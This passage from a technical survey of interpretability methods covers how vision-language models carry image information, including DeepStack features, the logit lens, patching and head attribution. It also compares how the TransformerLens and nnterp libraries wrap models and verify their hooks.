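where $\mathrm{Attn}_j^{l}$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_j^{l}$ are the sublayer outputs and $v_j^{l}$ is the feature added after layer $l$. The stream is no longer the embedding plus the sublayer outputs.

This error is easy to miss because the model adds nothing at text positions, so the contributions at the last token still add up to the logit. The missing terms matter only when an analyst traces a head's input back to the visual positions. Comparing each layer's output with the next layer's input should reveal them. They enter by addition, so an attribution graph can include them as extra input nodes.

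Patching the visual tokens only at the input leaves three sets of features from the original image, which the model can still use. To replace the whole image, an analyst has to replace all four sets or patch the stream after the last addition.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, measured which set a model relies on. DeepStack is the name of this design and of the first model to use it. They took 64 photographs and recoloured two objects in each, one at a time, from red to blue. They then swapped in the recoloured object's features either at the input or at all the later layers, and asked about its colour. The scores below are the net share of answers that changed to blue, minus the same share for an unchanged object in the photograph:

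| Model | Later additions | Changed at the input | Changed at later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Granite Vision 4.1-4B | 7 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| DeepStack-L-Vicuna-7B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The design doesn't determine which features decide the answer. One likely reason is that the models add different features. DeepStack's later features come from a higher-resolution view of the image, while Qwen3-VL's come from intermediate layers of the encoder.

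However, the later features in Qwen3-VL do affect its answers. In a test with synthetic striped shapes, later features with the wrong stripe direction changed 20% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers when the input image was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without conflicting features, the model answered every question correctly in both conditions, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

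When Du and colleagues set either DeepStack's input features or its later features to zero, the model lost at most 3.45 percentage points on questions about the attributes of objects in photographs. Ablation would therefore suggest that the later features hardly matter, although they decide most answers when the two sets conflict.

### Positions in two dimensions

LLaVA-1.5 numbers its visual tokens in reading order. A patch's right-hand neighbour is one position away, but the patch below it is 24 positions away, and the rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys accordingly.

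Qwen3-VL gives each visual token separate position numbers for time, height and width, and each rotating pair in a head uses one of the three. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, assigned each axis a separate block of pairs, so the axes had different ranges of rotation speeds. Qwen3-VL alternates the axes so that each has both fast and slow pairs.

A head then has a different QK form for every combination of vertical and horizontal offsets. In a 24-by-24 grid where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, there are 1,105 combinations, compared with 576 distances when the tokens are numbered in a single sequence. An analyst who moves a rotated key from one patch to another has to correct for both offsets.

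### The logit lens on visual tokens

Training usually computes the loss only on the text a model produces, so the activations at a visual position don't have to encode a prediction that the logit lens could read. The lens still returns a ranked list of vocabulary items there, and the top items sometimes name what the image patch shows.

This happens at different depths for different objects. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), visual tokens on a hat and a bowl gave the right noun in the earliest layers, while those on a plate gave nothing useful until the middle layers. Words for colours and materials, such as "red" and "glass", appeared later than the nouns. The readings depended only on the image, because the visual tokens came before the question and could not attend to it. If the question came first, the readings could depend on both.

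Late layers don't guarantee a useful reading either. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that the lens on layers 26 to 28 often returned commas, articles and prepositions for image patches. Removing a component common to text representations changed the readings for the same patches to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that the output vocabulary is the wrong thing to compare visual tokens with. Their method runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores the vectors of the words in context at eight layers. It then finds the stored vectors most similar to a visual token. They compared this with the logit lens and with the nearest rows of the embedding matrix in 15 models. A language model judged whether any of the top five words fitted the image:

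| Method | Visual tokens compared with | Share judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Rows of the unembedding matrix | 24% |
| Embedding lens | Rows of the embedding matrix | 32% |
| LatentLens | Caption words in context | 68% |

These figures are averages over all layers. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the logit lens scored below 25% in the early layers. It reached 60% to 80% in late layers of the three models built on OLMo, but stayed low in all layers of three others. The tuned lens did no better.

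Visual tokens at the input most resembled text vectors from the middle of the language model, often around layer 8 or 16, which helps explain why both vocabulary matrices decode them poorly. The logit lens also sometimes returns what would come next instead of what the visual token represents. For one visual token in an image of written text, for example, LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

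The comparison favours LatentLens in some respects. Its words come from image captions, which mostly name visible things, and the judge saw them as whole words, while the other methods could return fragments. A word also counted if it described something elsewhere in the image, which makes a chance match more likely. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information LatentLens finds, so a good description shows only that the visual token resembles those words.

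### Substitutes for a matched pair of images

In text, replacing one word usually gives a matched pair of prompts for activation patching. But two photographs differ in background, lighting and layout, so the same visual position may show a dog's ear in one and grass in the other. Models such as Qwen3-VL use more tokens for larger images, so even the number of positions may differ.

The easiest substitute is random noise. Liu and colleagues added noise with three times the standard deviation of the visual tokens, which reduced accuracy to chance. Adding noise works on any image, but it gives the language model vectors that no real image would produce. For text models, Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead. They suspect that some corruption methods make interpretations unreliable by pushing the model outside its normal range.

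Other substitutes keep the image realistic. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) swaps the image for one of a related object, such as a goat for a puppy, but the rest of the picture may change too. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits a single object, attribute or relation. Recolouring, as Du and colleagues did, changes even less, although the encoder can spread even a local edit to other visual tokens. For questions about left and right, researchers can mirror the image.

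*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) instead keeps the image fixed and changes the prompt. It uses pictures that contradict common knowledge, and asks either what the picture shows or what is normally true. It then patches activations at the last token between the two runs. Because the visual input is identical in both, the experiment can show what makes a model rely on one source of information over the other, but not where the image's content is stored.

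### How the corruption changes the result

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that the choice of corruption can reverse a conclusion. They studied two routes from an image to an answer. Information can move from the visual tokens directly to the last token, or it can pass through the question's tokens first.

In their first test, Qwen3-VL-4B saw one image while the question's tokens held the states from another image with a different answer. In the second, they replaced the image with noise and again supplied the question's tokens with their states from a real image. In the third, they used the normal image and blocked the last token from attending to it. The results on natural images were:

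| Task | Answer follows the visual tokens when the two conflict | Accuracy with a noise image | Change in accuracy when direct reading is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 96.7% | 81.9% | +1.4 points |
| Relation between two objects | 8.6% | 94.9% | −1.5 points |
| Location of an object | 10.1% | 95.8% | +3.6 points |

When real images conflicted, the model almost always named the object in the visual tokens. The noise test alone would have suggested that it names objects from information in the question's tokens. Blocking direct reading of the visual tokens would have correctly suggested that the model can name objects without it, but wouldn't have shown whether the model normally uses it. The question's tokens apparently hold a second copy of the information, which the model uses when the first is missing.

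In the blocking test, Salazar and colleagues did not block the special tokens that mark parts of the prompt, so some information may have passed through those tokens instead of through the question. The noise test is more direct evidence for a second copy.

The wording of the task also affects the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, naming an object relied more on the question's tokens. A claim about the route therefore applies to a particular task and prompt format.

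Liu and colleagues used noise to study why models report objects that are not in an image. For each of five models, they took 1,000 questions about absent objects and restored one sublayer at a time to its noise-free output. They found 26 to 48 sublayers per model whose effects differed clearly between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. One group of these sublayers helped more on the questions the model got right and, on average, pushed it towards the wrong answer on the others.

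This reversal is partly expected, because restoring a noise-free activation tends to move the model back towards its original answer, which was wrong on those questions. A separate experiment without noise gives better evidence that the remaining sublayers contribute to the errors. When Liu and colleagues scaled down those sublayers' outputs, false reports fell by up to 76%, and accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points.

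### Removing heads one at a time or together

Kim and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry information from image to text in ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families. They asked for the main object in each photograph and kept 200 photographs for which each model answered correctly. To cut a head off from the image, they replaced its keys and values at the visual positions with averages over 100 other images, so the head could still attend to text. In a grouped-query model, this replacement requires a separate copy of the keys and values for each query head.

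Cutting off single heads showed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the image's effect on the answer's logit. Kim and colleagues therefore cut off a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph, and fitted a linear model:

$$\hat{\pi}(z) = b + \sum_n \theta_n z_n$$

Here $z_n$ is 1 if head $n$ can read the image and 0 if it can't, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted logit, scaled so that the true value is 0 when every head is cut off from the image and 1 when none are. The coefficient $\theta_n$ is the importance attributed to head $n$. The method is called head attribution.

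Suppose three heads carry the same information and any one of them is enough to raise the logit from 0 to 1. Cutting off only one leaves the logit at 1, so all three look useless. If the analyst instead cuts off each head with a probability of 75%, the other two heads are both cut off 56% of the time, so each head gets a coefficient of about 0.56.

The three coefficients add up to 1.69, although the heads together contribute only 1. Head attribution is therefore good at finding heads that can carry the information, but its coefficients don't measure each head's share of the contribution in the intact model. They describe a model with most of its routes cut, and Salazar and colleagues' results show that such a model may use different routes from the intact one.

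The linear model nevertheless explained an average of between 77% and 92% of the logit's variance on held-out combinations of heads, depending on the model studied. Choosing the heads with the highest coefficients preserved 80% of the logit with fewer heads than choosing them by attention weights or single-head ablation. Many more heads had to be removed to bring the logit below 20% than had to be kept to preserve 80%, and this gap grew with model size, which suggests that some heads are redundant.

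The important heads were mostly in the middle and late layers. A head's attention to the image did not predict the head's importance. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. The coefficients were similar for nine other wordings of the question, with cosine similarities of 0.91 or more. The method takes a lot of compute, about 0.8 GPU-hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

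### Where object information sits

Kim and colleagues then found that the important heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B send image information mainly to parts of the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the answer, and to the colon after it. Letting only three of the roughly 20 text tokens receive image information preserved 97.7% of the logit that those heads produced. The question's tokens received almost none, which agrees with Salazar and colleagues' finding that models don't normally name objects through those tokens.

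To find the source of the information, Kim and colleagues repeated the regression on visual tokens in LLaVA models, cutting off a random 75% of them each time. Most of the important tokens lay on the object, but only a few of the object's tokens mattered. Some important tokens lay in the background, possibly because vision encoders can store information about the whole image in patches with little content of their own. Ablating only the tokens on the object could therefore leave part of the object's identity in place.

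Attention predicted the importance of tokens better than the importance of heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token's attention weight correlated with its coefficient at 0.70, though many tokens with high attention did not affect the answer.

Colour may be more local than identity. Du and colleagues replaced only the visual tokens that overlapped the recoloured object's box, which changed about two thirds or more of the answers in the two Qwen models above. When they swapped the positions of two synthetic objects, the edit affected the object that now occupied the edited position. The studies used different models, so they don't directly show that a single model stores colour and identity differently.

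### Circuit tracing in Gemma 3

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, which has 34 layers. They trained a transcoder for each MLP on a mixture of plain text, captioned images and questions about images. Each transcoder has 163,840 features, of which 48 can be active at a time.

These transcoders explained more of the MLPs' output than ones trained only on text, especially in the middle layers. But each set was scored on the kind of data it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how badly a text-only transcoder would do on visual tokens. Scoring both sets on the same images would show this.

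Gemma 3's visual tokens attend to one another in both directions, so a later visual token can influence an earlier one. Code written only for attention to earlier positions would omit these connections. Yang and colleagues adapted their graphs to include them.

The graphs begin at the 256 visual tokens. Yang and colleagues labeled each feature active on those tokens by looking at the images that activated it most, with heat maps of where the encoder had attended. They acknowledge that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region. Collecting the activations for about 1,000 features in one graph took 20 GPU-hours, partly because an image's 256 tokens may provide no more information about a feature than one word would.

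Yang and colleagues found features that respond to both a word and the matching picture, mainly from about layer 20 onward. In one test, the model completed "This is the planet" for a picture of Mars. Suppressing the visual features for Mars and activating those for Earth changed the output to concepts related to Earth. This supports the features' labels, but they judged the results by inspection, and they intervened in the copy of the model with transcoders, so the original model might respond differently.

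A graph that starts at the projection leaves out the encoder, so it can't always show where an error arose. For example, a model shown a picture of a six-fingered hand answered "5". Its graph contained a path from the image through a visual hand feature and features for the number five, but no feature for six. The logit for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits. Either the encoder failed to represent the sixth finger or the language model ignored it, and the graph can't distinguish these explanations. Training a probe to count fingers from the visual tokens would help, because success would show that the information had reached the language model.

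### Models trained on images and text together

The order of training may affect how far these results apply to other models. Krojer and colleagues trained only the projection in their own nine models, and the language models had learned only from text. Kim and colleagues found that similar heads carry image information in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which share a language model. They suggest that the language model partly determines which heads carry it.

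Qwen3-VL is further from that starting point. Qwen first trained only the projection, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the encoder, projection and language model together on about 2.1 trillion tokens of images, video and text. The language model began as a text model, but the joint training let its weights adapt to images.

A model trained on both images and text from the start inherits no heads from a text-only model. Some of these models also convert images into discrete codes with their own vocabulary entries. These entries aren't words, so the logit lens may return a code that a reader can't interpret.

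There is much less evidence about these models. Salazar and colleagues cite *The Narrow Gate*, a 2025 study of them by Serra and colleagues, and its title describes communication between image and text as localised. If most of the information does pass through a few positions, ablating those positions should have a large effect, unlike cutting off single heads in LLaVA. An analyst should therefore test single positions in such a model before running thousands of group ablations.

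## How tool libraries handle the differences and check their work

Researchers usually access a model's activations through a library. The libraries compared here all load open models from Transformers, Hugging Face's collection of model code, in which every model family has its own structure and names. For example, the layers are under `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and under `model.layers` in Llama. An interpretability library has to hide these differences without changing what the model computes.

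### Three designs

Before version 3, TransformerLens reimplemented every model by converting its weights to fit HookedTransformer, a general transformer class with many settings. This gave every model the same hooks, including hooks for single heads. But someone had to rebuild each new architecture by hand, and any mistake made the copy differ from the original. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, a number of models in version 2.9.0 behaved more like the Hugging Face versions than before. Version 2.15.1 corrected the rotary embeddings for Llama.

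TransformerLens 3.0 came out in April 2026. Its new class, TransformerBridge, keeps the Hugging Face code and attaches hooks to it through an adapter, a short description of where each part of the model is (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*).

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) uses a third design. It builds on nnsight, a library for reading and overwriting intermediate values in Hugging Face models, and renames the modules so that every model has numbered `layers`, each with a `self_attn` and an `mlp`. It otherwise leaves the original code unchanged.

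| | Reimplementing (TransformerLens 2) | Wrapping (TransformerLens 3) | Renaming (nnterp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs | The library's own transformer | Hugging Face's, with attention rebuilt for some families | Hugging Face's |
| Work for a new family | A full implementation | An adapter | A list of names, often built in |
| Uniform access to | All activations, by head | The same, where the adapter provides it | Inputs and outputs of layers, attention and MLPs, and some attention patterns |
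| Main risk | The copy differs from the original | A wrong adapter or rebuilt step | Changes in Hugging Face's code |

TransformerBridge wraps a model's original code, but its results can still differ from the original because it recalculates attention for some families to offer hooks on attention scores and patterns. TransformerLens commit messages describe two such errors. For ERNIE 4.5, which pairs neighbouring rotary coordinates, the recalculation used Llama's pairing instead and changed the logits by up to 13.6. For BitNet, it left out a normalisation step, and the logits were off by hundreds. The developers measured both errors against Hugging Face's outputs and corrected them.

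nnterp avoids this risk because it doesn't recalculate anything, but it gives uniform access to fewer activations. Its project page, nnterp's *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, still lists access to queries, keys and values as a future feature. Users can reach them through nnsight under the original names, but their code then depends on the model family again. The same page contrasts nnterp with TransformerLens on the grounds that TransformerLens reimplements models, which is no longer true of TransformerBridge.

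### What an adapter has to declare

An adapter for TransformerLens has three parts. The first is a set of facts about the model. For a Llama-style model, these include RMSNorm, rotary embeddings, a gated MLP and the number of KV heads. The second part matches the library's names to Hugging Face's:

| TransformerLens | Hugging Face's Llama |
|---|---|
| `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` |
| `blocks` | `model.layers` |
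| `ln1`, `ln2` | `input_layernorm`, `post_attention_layernorm` |
| `attn`: `q`, `k`, `v`, `o` | `self_attn`: `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj`, `o_proj` |
| `mlp`: `gate`, `in`, `out` | `mlp`: `gate_proj`, `up_proj`, `down_proj` |
| `ln_final`, `unembed` | `model.norm`, `lm_head` |

The third part contains rules for splitting the weight matrices into heads. For Llama, the rules split the query matrix into one piece per query head, and the key and value matrices into one piece per KV head. Other families need special rules. CodeGen stores its queries, keys and values in one matrix with four partitions, and according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, each partition has the order query, value, key. Code that assumed the usual order would swap keys and values while still producing the correct shapes.

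An adapter for a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral is much the same, except that it replaces the MLP component with one that treats the whole expert layer as a single unit. Hugging Face stores the weights of all 64 experts in an OLMoE layer in two large arrays, so individual experts aren't separate modules that a hook could attach to. To measure how much each expert contributes to a prediction, an analyst has to calculate each expert's output using those arrays.

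The component also can't handle ordinary MLP layers in the Qwen3 expert family, so TransformerLens supports only the models in that family that have experts in every layer.

The OLMo and OLMoE adapters deliberately skip a step that limits the size of queries, keys and values in some of these models. They skip it because Hugging Face's implementation conflicts with hooks on gradients. The developers expect little effect because the limits are typically 100 or more and activations rarely reach them. A comparison on a few ordinary prompts could therefore show a perfect match even if the adapter and the original differ on unusual prompts.

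### Coverage by feature

Larson counts 48 architectures and 9,000 models in the first release of TransformerLens version 3, compared with about two dozen model families in version 2.0. The project counts every Hugging Face model that fits an adapter, and its front page now lists more than 50 families. Dumas gives 16 families for nnterp in one place and 21 in another. The same paper's list of 26 tested model classes is a better guide, though the number of families depends on whether, for example, three generations of Gemma count as one.

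| Feature | TransformerLens 3 has adapters for | nnterp's tested classes include |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel blocks | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, CodeGen, Cohere, Falcon, Phi | GPT-J |
| Grouped-query attention with RoPE | Llama, Mistral, Qwen3, Granite and others | Llama, Mistral, Qwen3 and others |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek-V3 | None |
| Experts | Mixtral, OLMoE, gpt-oss, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 | Mixtral, gpt-oss, Qwen3, GLM-4, ERNIE 4.5, DBRX |
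| State-space layers | Mamba, Mamba-2 | None |
| Hybrid stacks | Granite, Qwen3.5, Qwen3-Next | None |
| Images | LLaVA, Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 |

A library can support a model without giving access to all of its parts. nnterp has no uniform way to read router scores, and its support for attention patterns is unfinished for four model classes, including gpt-oss. nnterp's *Documentation* shows that the library's main class also turns off multimodal models by default. The basic Qwen3.5 adapter in TransformerLens loads only the language model, although the published files include a vision encoder.

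Larson calls the first adapters for state-space and hybrid models rough proofs of concept. The Mamba adapters reproduce Hugging Face's outputs exactly and provide hooks on the main projections and a function that computes Mamba-2's hidden attention. The developers test these adapters separately from TransformerLens's standard verification suite, because that suite relies on the hook names and normalisation layers of a transformer.

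The library also distinguishes supported models from verified ones. Its function for listing models has an option to return only the verified ones, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module*. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the developers matched Hugging Face's logits exactly on a tiny model with the same architecture, but registered the full model as unverified because it needs larger hardware. Testing the tiny model checks the adapter's code but can't reveal problems caused by the full model's settings, size or number format.

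### Raw weights by default

HookedTransformer processed a model's weights when it loaded them, whereas TransformerBridge leaves them as Hugging Face stores them. An analyst who wants the old behaviour has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which by default applies four steps listed in the TransformerLens migration guide. It folds the normalisation parameters into the next weights (as described in the first section), subtracts the mean from everything that sublayers write to the residual stream, subtracts the average row from the unembedding matrix, and moves the value biases into the attention block's output bias.

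None of these steps changes the next-token probabilities of a model like GPT-2, so old code can run on raw weights without any sign of trouble. Direct logit attribution is the clearest case where it then gives wrong numbers. In the two-number example from the first section, the folded unembedding rows were (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome". Suppose the final normalisation has $\gamma = (0.5, 2)$. The raw rows are then (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), and code that uses them without multiplying by $\gamma$ gets these contributions to the lead of "Paris":

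| Write | Correct | Raw rows without $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| MLP | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The embedding favours "Rome" but now appears to favour "Paris". The model's real margin is still 1.2, so comparing the sum with that margin reveals the error.

Other calculations depend on the processing to different degrees:

| Calculation | Do raw and processed weights give the same result? |
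|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Yes |
| Activation patching, scored by the difference between two logits | Yes |
| Logit lens with the model's own final normalisation | Yes, for the probabilities |
| QK forms and products of weights from different layers | No, raw weights leave out $\gamma$ |
| Contribution to one token's logit | No, though differences between two tokens agree if the code includes $\gamma$ |
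| Setting a head's output to zero | No, if the head has a value bias |
| Lengths of stream vectors and the angles between them | No, if processing removes their means |

Because attention weights sum to one, a head with value bias $b_V$ writes the constant $W_O b_V$ wherever it attends. Ablating the head by zeroing its output removes this constant with raw weights but not with processed weights, where the constant is already in the block's output bias. Replacing the head's output with its average gives the same result either way.

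Subtracting each vector's mean can greatly change the cosine similarity between vectors. For example, (4, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 0.8, but after the subtraction they become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with a similarity of −1. A sparse autoencoder trained on processed activations may therefore work badly on raw ones, so anyone who reuses one has to match the processing as well as the model and layer.

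Some models need further corrections. Cohere's models multiply their logits by 1/16 by default, so attributions based on the raw unembedding matrix are 16 times too large. Qwen3.5 stores the query weights and the output gate's weights in one matrix. When TransformerLens processes the model, it keeps only the query half, as weight analysis requires. The hook for reading the gate is available only in unprocessed mode.

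### When Hugging Face changes its code

Libraries that run the original code also depend on its details. Layers in Hugging Face's Llama and Qwen models used to return a tuple, a list-like object whose first item held the activations. Since version 4.54 of Transformers, they have returned the activations directly. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments but does not name any.

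For example, a script might run 32 prompts together and add a steering vector to item 0 of a layer's output. Item 0 holds the activations for all 32 prompts in the old format, but only those for the first prompt in the new one. With the new format, the script still runs but steers only one prompt in 32, so the average effect shrinks accordingly. nnterp's `layers_output` property returns the activations in either format. Dumas adds that nnterp's automatic tests caught the change on the first day.

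Version 5 of Transformers caused similar problems. A commit listed in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* updates the library's tests for a new router score format, which includes scores only for the chosen experts. Entry 5 may no longer belong to expert 5, so a script written for the full list could assign a score to the wrong expert.

For OpenELM, the new loading procedure left two internal tables at zero. One sets the rotation speeds of the position embeddings, and the other stops tokens from attending to later ones. TransformerLens recalculates both after loading. Comparing the wrapper with Hugging Face's model might not have revealed the problem, because both could have loaded with the same zeros and produced matching outputs.

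### Attention code that stores no patterns

For a text of 32,000 tokens, the attention patterns of 32 heads in one layer would fill about 66 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid storing them by processing the text in blocks and adding up the weighted values as they go. They return the same head outputs, apart from rounding, but they never hold the full pattern in memory, so no hook can read or change it.

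To get attention patterns, an analyst has to switch to the slower "eager" implementation, which computes the whole table. nnterp does this when the user sets `enable_attention_probs=True`. Its *Model Validation & Testing* shows that nnterp raises an error if the user also requests a fast implementation, a conflict that could otherwise cause a silent error. nnterp then finds the pattern by following a variable inside Hugging Face's code. Dumas warns that this may stop working if a new release renames the variable.

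TransformerLens also switches some model families, such as Gemma 2, to eager attention. The developers note that this causes small numerical differences. These rarely matter, but in a mixture-of-experts model they could change which expert processes a token when two experts are nearly tied.

### A hook after the output projection

A serious error is possible even on GPT-2. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was meant to ablate attention heads but set part of the attention block's output to zero. The output matrix has already mixed the heads by that point. In the smallest GPT-2, the block's output has 768 numbers, so code can still split it into 12 pieces of 64, but these pieces no longer correspond to heads.

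Suppose two heads produce one number each, 2 and 1, and the output matrix returns their sum and difference, (3, 1). Removing the first head correctly means setting the 2 to zero before the multiplication, which gives (1, −1). The misplaced hook instead sets the first output number to zero, which gives (0, 1) and removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang compared the two versions on sequences of four words followed by the first three again, where the model should predict the fourth. Huang measured how much each ablation lowered that word's log-probability. Across GPT-2's 144 heads, the two versions' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and none of the five most important heads were the same. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and again no top heads matched. Huang doesn't estimate how many published studies contain this mistake.

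The hook belongs at the input of the output projection. For models with a separate output projection, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists this hook as `attn.o.hook_in`. nnterp's `attentions_output` returns the whole block's output after the projection, so splitting it into heads would repeat the error.

### What the checks can prove

TransformerLens compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model. When a user loads a model, nnterp checks the shapes of activations, whether attention weights sum to one, and whether changing them affects the output. Huang's tests instead examine exactly which numbers the ablation changes. Each kind of check leaves something open:

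| Check | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs match the original | The wrapper computes the same function on the tested inputs | Hooks may be at the wrong points |
| Activations have the expected shape | The hook returns an array of the right kind | It may be another activation of the same shape |
| Attention weights sum to one | The hook returns weights from after the softmax | The model may change them before using them |
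| Changing the activation changes the output | The activation influences the model | It may mix several components |
| Only the chosen head's numbers change | The ablation removes that head | The head may have no distinct function |

The misplaced hook would pass the first two checks and the fourth, because it doesn't affect the model until someone uses it, the output has the expected width, and zeroing part of it changes the logits. Only the last check in the table detects the mistake. Huang's version confirms that the correct hook clears the chosen head's 64 numbers and leaves the rest unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output.

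Shape checks similarly cannot distinguish between different vectors of the same shape. For example, the model-structure page in TransformerLens lists `attn.hook_out` both as the attention block's output and as the residual stream after attention. These have the same shape, but the residual stream also includes the layer's input. An analyst can tell which one the hook returns by subtracting the layer's input from the returned value and checking whether the result equals the attention block's output.

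Tests of single components can also use the wrong settings. Gemma 3 uses one set of rotation speeds in most layers and another in a few. The component tests in TransformerLens apply the first set to every layer, so they don't test those few layers as they run in the model. The developers accept this as a compromise.

Developers can check that a test catches errors by breaking the code on purpose. For example, FalconMamba adds a normalisation step to Mamba's recurrence. When TransformerLens's developers removed that step from their version, the error relative to the original rose from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001. Passing a test that fails without the step shows that the step is present and necessary.

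Even a perfect wrapper doesn't show which parts of the model are meaningful units. A grouped-query model and its ungrouped copy give identical outputs, so an analyst can't tell from the outputs which version to study, or whether single heads are the right unit in either.

That requires experiments on the model itself. With the correct hook, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. So these heads do matter, but the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic questions was weak ($p = 0.078$), and weaker still in a larger run ($p = 0.274$). In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did matter more for copying ($p = 0.001$).
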